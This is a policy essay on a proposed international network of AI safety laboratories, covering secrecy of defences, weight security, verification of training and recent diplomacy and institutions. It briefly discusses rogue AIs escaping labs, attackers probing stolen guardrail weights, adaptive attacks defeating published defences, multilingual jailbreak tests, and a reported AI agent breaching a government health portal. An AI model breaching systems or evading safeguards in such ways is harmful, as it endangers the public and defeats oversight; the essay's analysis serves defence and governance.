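| Main gain | Most of the chips and leading companies | Independence from both dominant powers | Rules and warnings that reach almost every frontier developer |
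| Main loss | Dependence on one very large member | Too little compute to match the leaders | Members could not trust each other with secrets |

The compute figures are based on the *Blueprint*'s estimates of where the chips are. Companies own most of those chips, so the governments would control much less compute than the figures suggest.

A group of democracies could include the United States, as Bengio's Five Eyes suggestion of August 2023 would have. The United States would bring the leading companies and some of the best-funded intelligence agencies. But it would be so much larger than the other members that they could not counterbalance it if it turned authoritarian.

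The United States may not want to join. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. His government seems unlikely to accept an umbrella organisation with authority over the pace of American research.

The founders would also need a definition of democracy. They could require free elections, independent courts and parliamentary control of the security agencies, and review each member against these standards every few years. Control of the security agencies may matter most, because those agencies would work closely with the laboratories. A strict definition would exclude some countries with useful researchers or chips, but loosening it to admit them would weaken the reason for limiting membership to democracies.

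By joining, middle powers would avoid depending on the United States or China. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the *Blueprint*, calls this a third path between relying on American or Chinese systems and falling behind. But the US think tank Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. It also doubts that separate national projects costing a few billion dollars each would make much difference. It advises concentrating on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and legal control matter more than price. Defences for hospitals and power grids would fit this advice well.

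The network could involve rivals without giving them access to its laboratories. China could exchange incident warnings with the network, or help develop ways to verify agreements, without seeing any defensive methods. This would do more than an alliance of democracies to reduce the risk of an arms race, but it would not provide a joint defence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing to superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council, and each would check independently that the other was complying. Other powerful states might join the council later.

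Such a treaty would need only two signatures to cover most frontier development, but middle powers would have little say in it. The treaty would also conflict with part of Bengio's plan, because a laboratory trying to build an AI that could outsmart a superintelligent rogue AI would be doing the research the treaty prohibits. The network would have to limit itself to work such as verified software and DNA screening, or negotiate an exemption that other countries would probably distrust.

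### Two layers of sharing

The three memberships are compatible if each covers different work. Bengio's proposal already has two layers. The democracies would develop defences in confidence, while every country would receive common safety standards and probably some of the laboratories' safety methods. Members would also benefit from the wider layer, because a rogue AI that escaped from a careless laboratory elsewhere would threaten them.

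The essay has no rule for deciding what belongs in each layer, and some methods could go in either. A guardrail, for example, could help a company in any country prevent an accident, but an attacker could study it to find a way around it. A reasonable rule would be to sort methods by how much protection they would lose if an attacker read about them. A list of the signs a defence uses to recognise an attack would lose most of its value, while a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind would lose none.

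The network should also release software repairs to everybody at the same time, even if it keeps secret the tool that found the flaws. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a repair removes. Suppose the members install a repair on 1 March, attackers work out the flaw in three days, and other countries receive the repair on 1 April. Those countries are then exposed for four weeks to an attack that the members' repair made easier.

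### The Global South's claim

Countries outside the coalition could ask for protection, a share of the benefits or a say in what the laboratories do. Protection is the easiest to justify by the members' own interests, because criminals can use unprotected computers in one country to attack another, and a pathogen that spreads unnoticed in a poor country will soon reach rich ones.

A promise to share the benefits would not ensure that everyone receives them. Bengio wants the network to share medical discoveries, but if a drug company receives one and sets a high price for the medicine, people in Malawi may never get it. The network could require companies to license its discoveries cheaply in poor countries. The Medicines Patent Pool, an organisation backed by the United Nations, has negotiated such licences for HIV drugs since 2010.

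The claim to a say in decisions is harder to satisfy. A laboratory accident in Toronto could harm people in Lagos, whose government had no vote on the experiment. At the launch of the China-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Bengio's proposed link to the United Nations would give countries without a vote a voice on general standards, but not on the laboratories' secret work. They could at least help decide which experiments are too dangerous for anybody to run.

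Some governments want access to computing power and AI models. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official called for this access to be fair and affordable for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The network could meet part of this demand cheaply by providing an eight-chip server to each of 100 countries, which would cost $40 million in total at $50,000 a chip. National teams could use the servers to search public software for flaws or analyse wastewater samples.

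The servers should run only models whose theft the members could tolerate. If each of the 100 sites had a 2% chance per year of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 87%. Openly released models don't have this problem. For more sensitive models, the network could keep the weights at home and answer questions remotely, although countries that depended on this service might fear that the members would switch it off.

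### Why secrecy, and how much

Bengio argues for keeping defences confidential because a rogue AI with internet access, or people who wanted to build one, could read every published paper and design attacks that get around a new defence. He compares this secrecy to that of military research, except that he expects the conflict to be between humanity and rogue AIs.

Experience with machine learning partly supports him. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences against inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system. They studied how each defence worked and got past all thirteen. But the result also supports publishing. The developers had tested their defences and believed in them, and only outsiders found the weaknesses. If the defences had been secret, somebody might have relied on them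 for years.

Cryptographers generally prefer openness. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but a new cipher takes much longer to design and distribute.

Later experience has mostly supported Kerckhoffs. Police and emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, whose designers kept its encryption algorithms secret from the 1990s. In 2023, Dutch researchers who had reconstructed the algorithms revealed that one algorithm cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This leaves about 4 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. By contrast, researchers around the world spent about two years trying to break the published candidates for AES, a cipher that now protects much of the internet,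 before the US standards agency chose the winner in 2000.

AI defences are harder to divide into a system and a key. Suppose a guardrail misses one in 10,000 versions of an attack. An attacker with a copy of its weights could try 100,000 versions in private and expect to find about ten that work. Without a copy, the attacker has to try them on the live system, which blocks and records almost all of them. The weights are therefore worth keeping secret, like a key, although they cost far more to replace. Alarm thresholds and the questions in safety tests are also worth keeping secret. The general design can be shared, because it lets outsiders look for mistakes without giving them what they need to test attacks in private.

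The network could also get outside scrutiny without publishing its work. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, five reviewers inside a laboratory have a 41% chance of finding it. Adding twenty outside reviewers who agree to confidentiality raises this to 93%. The outside reviewers would have to come from different institutions and use different methods, or they would tend to miss the same things.

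Secrecy also makes it harder for taxpayers to find out what they are paying for. Many democracies oversee their intelligence agencies through small committees with access to secrets, but agencies often share information on the condition that the recipient gets their consent before passing it on. In some countries this condition applies even to passing information to the overseers. If the network adopted the same rule, each member could block scrutiny by every other member's parliament. The founders could set up a joint committee with the right to see all of the laboratories' work, and they could publish budgets, locations and the number of serious incidents.

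### How a secret laboratory looks from outside

Foreign governments would have even less information, and they would face the problem that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Measures one state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. Those states respond with measures of their own, and all of them may end up in more danger even though none of them wanted a conflict.

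Jervis argued that the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, and mildest when defence has the advantage and the difference is obvious, as with a fortress that cannot move.

A secret AI laboratory is hard to distinguish from an offensive one because much of its research is dual use. For engineered pathogens, where attackers probably have the advantage, such a laboratory would come close to Jervis's worst case of the security dilemma, in which attack is easier than defense and states can't tell which one a rival is preparing for. For software, the dilemma should become milder if defenders learn to find and repair most flaws.

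A foreign government might react strongly even if it thought the laboratory was probably harmless. Suppose its analysts see a 20% chance that the laboratory is preparing attacks, and consider being unprepared for an attack ten times as bad as starting their own programme unnecessarily. They should then start a programme whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a 20% chance would be more than enough.

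Releasing repairs would signal peaceful intent more convincingly than a statement would, because a laboratory that repairs a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it. A dishonest laboratory could still repair minor flaws and keep the most useful ones secret to exploit later. The network could also publish each laboratory's purpose and general methods, and keep only the details secret. Hiding a laboratory's existence would do much more diplomatic damage than hiding its alarm thresholds.

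### The cost of spreading secrets

The network's secrets become harder to protect as more sites hold them. If each of ten sites has a 2% chance per year of losing a secret they all hold, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over five years it is 64%. To bring the whole network's annual risk down to 2%, each site would have to cut its own to about 0.2%.

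Some sites will be less secure than others. If nine sites have a 1% risk and the tenth has a 10% risk, the overall risk is again about 18%. Halving the risk at the nine safer sites would lower the overall risk only to 14%, but cutting the tenth site's risk to 1% would lower it to 9.6%. The network should therefore spend its security budget first on its weakest member, or give that member fewer secrets.

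In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
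| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Sites that held frontier weights would need SL5, because the most capable states would want to steal the weights. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require new research and help from national-security agencies. A coalition of middle powers might have to protect its weights from both American and Chinese agencies, without help from either.

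RAND also recommends keeping copies of the weights on as few systems as possible and limiting how many people can reach them, which conflicts with spreading the work and keeping backup copies in several countries. The members could reduce the conflict by giving each secret only to the sites that need it. If three sites hold a secret instead of ten, the annual risk of a leak falls from 18% to 5.9%. Partner laboratories that verify software or test open models could work at a lower security level, as long as their computers could not be used to get into the core sites.

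### Work that rivals could do together

Some research needs little secrecy, even between rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify such research. Bengio is a co-author, which suggests he sees a role for countries outside the coalition in at least some of the research.

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being better protected, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Today, Bucknall and colleagues report, American and Chinese AI researchers work together more often than researchers from any other two countries.

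They considered whether joint work might make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. They asked these questions about four areas of research and judged verification and shared protocols to be less difficult than the other two.

Verification means checking a specific claim, such as how much compute a training run used. This reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An inspector who confirms that a model learned from a particular set of data need not discover what else is in the model. Governments are also more likely to trust a method they helped to design. The main dangers are that inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or that a participant might build a secret way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people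 who find weaknesses in them.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly contain what participants already know, so nobody has to reveal much. The danger is political, because states and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier. A country could use a joint computing cluster for harmful research, and a participant could hide a back door in it. Software for running tests is much safer to share. In a pilot exercise, the network of national AI safety institutes used one platform from the United Kingdom and another from Singapore.

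The risk of sharing varies most for evaluations. Two countries could safely compare how often a model gives false answers in Arabic or Hindi, and would benefit from each other's knowledge of the languages. Sharing a test of a model's hacking ability might reveal weaknesses in a country's own systems, and might also teach a rival how to get more out of its models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step, which began as a simple instruction and improved performance on many tasks.

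Their ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, so it does not show where cooperation would do the most good. Verification is relatively low-risk and also valuable, since a treaty on frontier AI is worth little unless each side can check the other's compliance. Joint tests of dangerous capabilities might be more valuable than many protocols, though they are harder to arrange.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends that competitors cooperate on safety work that gives none of them much competitive advantage, as rival aircraft manufacturers do when they exchange safety information. Its examples include verification and common standards for managing risk. The paper came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them once they are in use.

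The Singapore Consensus commits no government to anything, and people who attend such a meeting are probably more willing to cooperate than their governments are. But the group has lasted, and contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry.

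### What goes to whom

Taken together, these arguments suggest a fairly detailed way to divide what the network produces.

| Material | Members | All governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of frontier systems | Core sites only | No | No |
| Unpublished methods that make AI more capable | Core sites only | No | No |
| Alarm thresholds and secret test questions | Sites that need them | No | No |
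| General design of a defence | Yes | Usually | Usually, after outside review |
| Flaws without a repair | Those who can help repair them | A warning if an attack is under way | After the repair |
| Software repairs | Yes | At the same time | At the same time |
| Incident reports | In full | Prompt warning and technical signs of the attack | Later summary |
| Verification tools and safety standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
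| Discoveries with safe uses, such as medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table makes more information public than Bengio's essay seems to, mainly the general design of a defence. A few defences would need exceptions because they only work if their design is secret. A decoy, for example, stops working once attackers know how to recognise it. The joint review committee could decide such cases, with a time limit after which the laboratory has to justify continued secrecy.

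### How members could check each other

Members would also have to check that the others were following the rules, without seeing each other's secrets. Arms control offers some precedents, such as the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

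An AI laboratory could similarly provide a sealed room with a computer, where visiting inspectors would run their tests and take away only the scores. This would prevent the inspectors from copying the model and the laboratory from keeping the test questions. Both sides would have to trust the computer, so each should be able to examine it beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure test environments that protect the questions, but these fall well short of a system that rival governments rely on.

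Checking how a laboratory trained a model is more complicated. It could proceed as follows:

1. During training, the laboratory divides its records into sections and calculates a digital fingerprint of each.
2. It gives the fingerprints to the inspectors immediately. They reveal nothing useful about the records, but the laboratory can no longer change a section without changing its fingerprint.
3. After training, the inspectors choose some sections at random.
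4. The laboratory repeats those parts of the training in a sealed room, and the inspectors check whether the results match.

If the laboratory has falsified 1% of the sections, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of catching it. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) and tested it on models much smaller than frontier models. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a careful cheat might exploit.

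Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less. Suppose Anna wants to prove to her colour-blind friend Ben that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers should convince Ben, but he still won't know which colour each ball is. A laboratory could use the same principle to prove that its model passed a test without revealing the model. But these proofs require far more computing than the calculation they cover, so they are probably impractical for a complete frontier training run.

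Chips that record their own use would be more convenient, but Bucknall and colleagues say such methods are at an early stage of development. The chips would have to resist tampering by an owner who could open them, and inspectors would need other checks, such as counting chips in shipments, in case the chips failed. Bucknall and colleagues also consider formal proofs about language models "severely underdeveloped". For now, members would mostly have to rely on inspectors, records and unannounced visits.

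These checks would miss a laboratory that its government had not declared. Other governments could probably detect a site with 100,000 chips from its power lines and cooling equipment, because it would use roughly 140 megawatts. But a site with 500 chips would use less than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary office building. Verification is therefore more promising for limits on frontier training than for a ban on small offensive projects.

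### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to discuss some of the topics that Bucknall and colleagues considered suitable. Their teams exchanged views on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

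ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments announced plans for another exchange by the end of November, but neither quoted passage mentions joint research.

The incident channel still lacks some basic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Warnings would also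 have to wait until somebody identifies the source, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* also describes model testing as part of the dialogue. By Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, agreeing on when to test should be fairly easy, but exchanging the methods that reveal a model's most dangerous abilities would be much harder.

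Cooperation continued alongside the conflict over chips. On 16 November, the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

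According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the exchange planned for November took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

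China has built a separate forum, WAICO. Its founding agreement, which 29 countries signed on 16 July, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The number of signatories has since risen to 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), which lists joint research and technology exchanges among the planned activities. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said at a November briefing that China's legislature had ratified the agreement and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

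The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that none of WAICO's original 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join. Unless many more countries join, WAICO cannot be the globally representative body that Bengio wants the network to work with. The United Nations is a better candidate. The network could still agree with WAICO on a common definition of an incident, provided neither side used it to protect its own companies.

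Neither WAICO nor the US-China channel would give middle powers everything they need. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The US-China channel would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia. A network could ask the US and China to send it the warnings they send each other, and offer reports of attacks on its members in return.

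## What governments have built so far

Middle powers already have a body that could pass on such warnings. Nine countries and the European Union created it to compare tests of AI models, and it does not build AI systems. Other parts of Bengio's proposal exist separately. Two governments jointly fund an independent laboratory, and a British programme pays for research in several countries. In November 2026, six governments and ten companies promised to share evaluations and warnings.

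### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

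This is close to the group of democracies Bengio had in mind, although Singapore might not meet a strict definition of democracy. But the institutes are not independent laboratories. The British one is part of a government department, the American one is part of a standards agency under the Commerce Department, and the AI Office, which represents the EU, is also a regulator. A new government can therefore change an institute's purpose without having to seize it.

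Both founding institutes changed in 2025. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, and added a team on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child abuse. Dropping those topics mattered little for the network, because Bengio's mission did not cover discrimination either, and the institute continued to study cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

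The American change went further. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for hacking ability and for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it must also assess foreign AI systems and protect American companies from what the government considers unnecessary foreign regulation. That duty to protect companies makes it an awkward partner for anyone who wants common rules that bind American developers.

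In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" but describes the work fairly accurately. The members compare measurement methods, and nobody in the network can order a laboratory to stop an experiment.

These changes were a mild test of Bengio's argument for spreading work across countries. The United States had been the network's first chair, and most of the leading developers are American. Yet the other members ran two more joint exercises in 2025, and the published reports on both do not list the United States as a participant. They could continue because each institute pays its own staff and uses its own computers, so a member had little to withhold from the others.

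The institutes' budgets also differ greatly. The British institute has about £66 million a year, while Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, less than a tenth as much per year. This gap matters little when they divide up a set of tests, but it would matter a great deal if the Canadian institute had to take over from the British one.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint exercises.

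| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | A mix of open and closed models | Agents that might leak data, commit fraud or hack |

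The 2024 pilot mainly tested whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same model. Getting matching results often took effort, because scores changed with small differences in method and with the techniques engineers use to make a large model cheaper to run.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a test server each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. If another institute allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, it will report 89%. Both figures are correct, but a government that compared them might conclude that the second institute had tested a far more dangerous system.

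*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two openly released models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Another language model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages reviewed them.

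The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the automated judge varied too, so a laboratory that used it without human reviewers could conclude that a model was safe when the judge had missed harmful answers. The exercise also found that literal translation was not enough. A question about fraud, for example, may need to mention a local payment system or identity document to test the same thing as the original.

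Although large for a human review, the sample was small for comparing languages. If the institutes had spread 6,000 prompts evenly across languages and harms, each combination would have had 120. If a model answers about 90% safely, two languages have to differ by nearly 8 percentage points for a given harm before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to run such tests than about which language is safest.

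The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking. The institutes took their tasks from public benchmarks and studied problems with the testing method rather than ranking the models. Testers have to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score, because an agent can fail a hacking task for reasons unrelated to its skill, such as a broken tool.

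These results matter because an umbrella organisation could not enforce a common safety threshold until its laboratories got roughly the same answer from the same test. Suppose the rules forbid a system that helps with a weapon in more than 1% of attempts. If one laboratory measures 0.5% and another measures 3% on the same system, whether the system is allowed depends on which laboratory tested it. NAAIMES has started on this problem, and the laboratory network could adopt its methods.

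The exercises avoided most of the difficulties of secrecy because they relied heavily on public tests and on models that the institutes could obtain without special access. Laboratories working on defence would also have to exchange results on unreleased systems and keep their test questions private. The American and British institutes did some of this in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But they needed the companies' permission, and only two governments took part.

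Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, for which more than 30 countries and several international bodies nominated advisers. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report reviews existing research and gives governments a common account of the evidence, which could help a network choose its priorities. The project does not run a laboratory or commission experiments.

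### LawZero as a first laboratory

LawZero comes closest to the kind of laboratory that Bengio described in 2023. He launched it in Montréal in June 2025, and BetaKit reports that it began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms later raised its funding from US$30 million to more than US$35 million.

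Canada and Germany greatly expanded the project on 16 September 2026 by promising up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which it converts to just over C$160 million. Together, these sums slightly exceed the announced maximum, perhaps because of rounding or the exchange rate.

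The nearly equal split helps LawZero stay independent, because neither government pays for most of the grant. But if either withdrew, LawZero would lose about half the money, and there is no third government to make up the difference or settle a dispute.

The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. If LawZero spent half of the full grant on chips at US$50,000 each, it could buy about 2,000. That would be enough for a good deal of research on Scientist AI and for training fairly large models, but it is about one-fiftieth of the minimum number of chips for a European gigafactory.

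It is unclear what the governments will receive in return. The Canadian and German ministers who commented in the announcement attached no public conditions and did not mention limits on military use, ownership of the results or a government's right to delay a release. The funding is "up to" C$300 million, so the full amount is not certain, and the agreements may well contain milestones. Publishing their terms would make it easier to judge whether LawZero can refuse a request from its funders.

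The earlier agreement between the two countries suggests what they expect. In February the Government of Canada described their Sovereign Technology Alliance as a platform for practical cooperation that would deliver "real capability and shared economic benefit". This does not oblige LawZero to produce something profitable, but a minister who has to defend the grant in three years may find it easier to point to jobs in Montréal and Berlin than to show that the work prevented an attack.

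LawZero satisfies several parts of the 2023 design. It is a non-profit with a safety mission, two democracies jointly fund it, and it will have researchers on two continents. However, it remains one laboratory with one board, and all the announced computing infrastructure is in Canada. If a future Canadian government seized that infrastructure, the researchers in Berlin would keep their knowledge but might have no system to run. Germany could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by hosting a backup.

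LawZero also relies heavily on one approach, Scientist AI. If it turns out to have a serious flaw, no partner organisation with a different design and comparable funding is ready to take over. LawZero's guardrails would count as defensive AI, but the laboratory has no programmes large enough to repair public software or detect new pathogens. A second laboratory outside Canada, using a different method, would probably bring governments closer to Bengio's network than doubling LawZero's budget would.

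### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds many small research teams instead of a central laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its early partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. The Canadian government presented its part in the partnership as an investment in both safer AI and economic growth (Government of Canada, 2025).

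By February 2026, OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, Microsoft had joined, and the fund had grown to more than £27 million. Its first grants supported 60 projects in eight countries. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also receive computing time. Bengio is on the project's expert advisory board.

A team in one country might use the money to study mathematical guarantees for AI behaviour, while another looks for ways to detect deception. Each works at its own institution with its own staff. This arrangement is quick to set up and makes it unlikely that all the research will fail for the same reason. Sixty teams can try more ideas than five national laboratories, and a government can join by adding money to the fund without negotiating who will host a data centre.

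The teams could not back each other up in an emergency, though. A university group with a £500,000 grant may discover a better way to test an agent, but it has no system that could stop one. The project also doesn't give its researchers a protected place to exchange dangerous results. It is better suited to research that anyone can safely publish, and a network could keep funding such research this way even after building its own laboratories.

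The project's reliance on company money is a separate problem. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the £27 million, so its departure would leave a noticeable gap. This is less worrying than a company owning a laboratory, because independent teams do the research and there are several other funders. But if the project began to fund work that made a strong case for delaying commercial models, its organisers would need to be able to continue that work without the companies' support.

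### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Diplomacy in autumn 2026 brought in more countries but created no new laboratories. A group of 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers. They include democracies such as Australia and Canada, and countries that Chatham House considers non-democracies, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

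That membership is too broad for sharing secret defences under Bengio's rules, but it could work well for incident warnings or common tests. It would also give middle powers more influence when they negotiate with companies, because a developer can ignore one small market more easily than twenty. Chatham House calls the statement "just a call to action", but suggests it may be an early sign of the tools and networks these countries need.

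The United Kingdom did not sign, which is a little surprising because it coordinates NAAIMES. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had nevertheless promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement. His government was also considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents, which could do more for a shared warning system than signing would.

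TVN24 reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a world institution to oversee the AI industry independently of the companies, two days before the LawZero announcement. This institution would be closer to the global body in Bengio's proposal than to the network. It would also be much harder to create than the network, because the countries with the most powerful developers would have to accept its authority.

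### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

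Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ. The list dated 9 November in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, including LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

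The Canadian list is safer to use for the day of signing. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that leaders of all three additional countries attended the meeting, but counts only six states as signatories. The Dutch list may therefore include participants who had not signed, or countries that endorsed the text shortly afterwards. The declaration remains open, so the number of signatories can change.

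The text also differs slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas where the participants want immediate results. The Canadian version mentions transparency, incident reporting and risk management at the same point, but not verification. This may just be an earlier draft, but it would still be worth correcting, because verification would let members trust each other's promises.

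### What the signatories promised

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is meant to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment and loss of control. The signatories would develop common technical standards and testing tools, and they recognised in the declaration that NAAIMES can help make results comparable. This gives the institutes' technical work a clearer political purpose.

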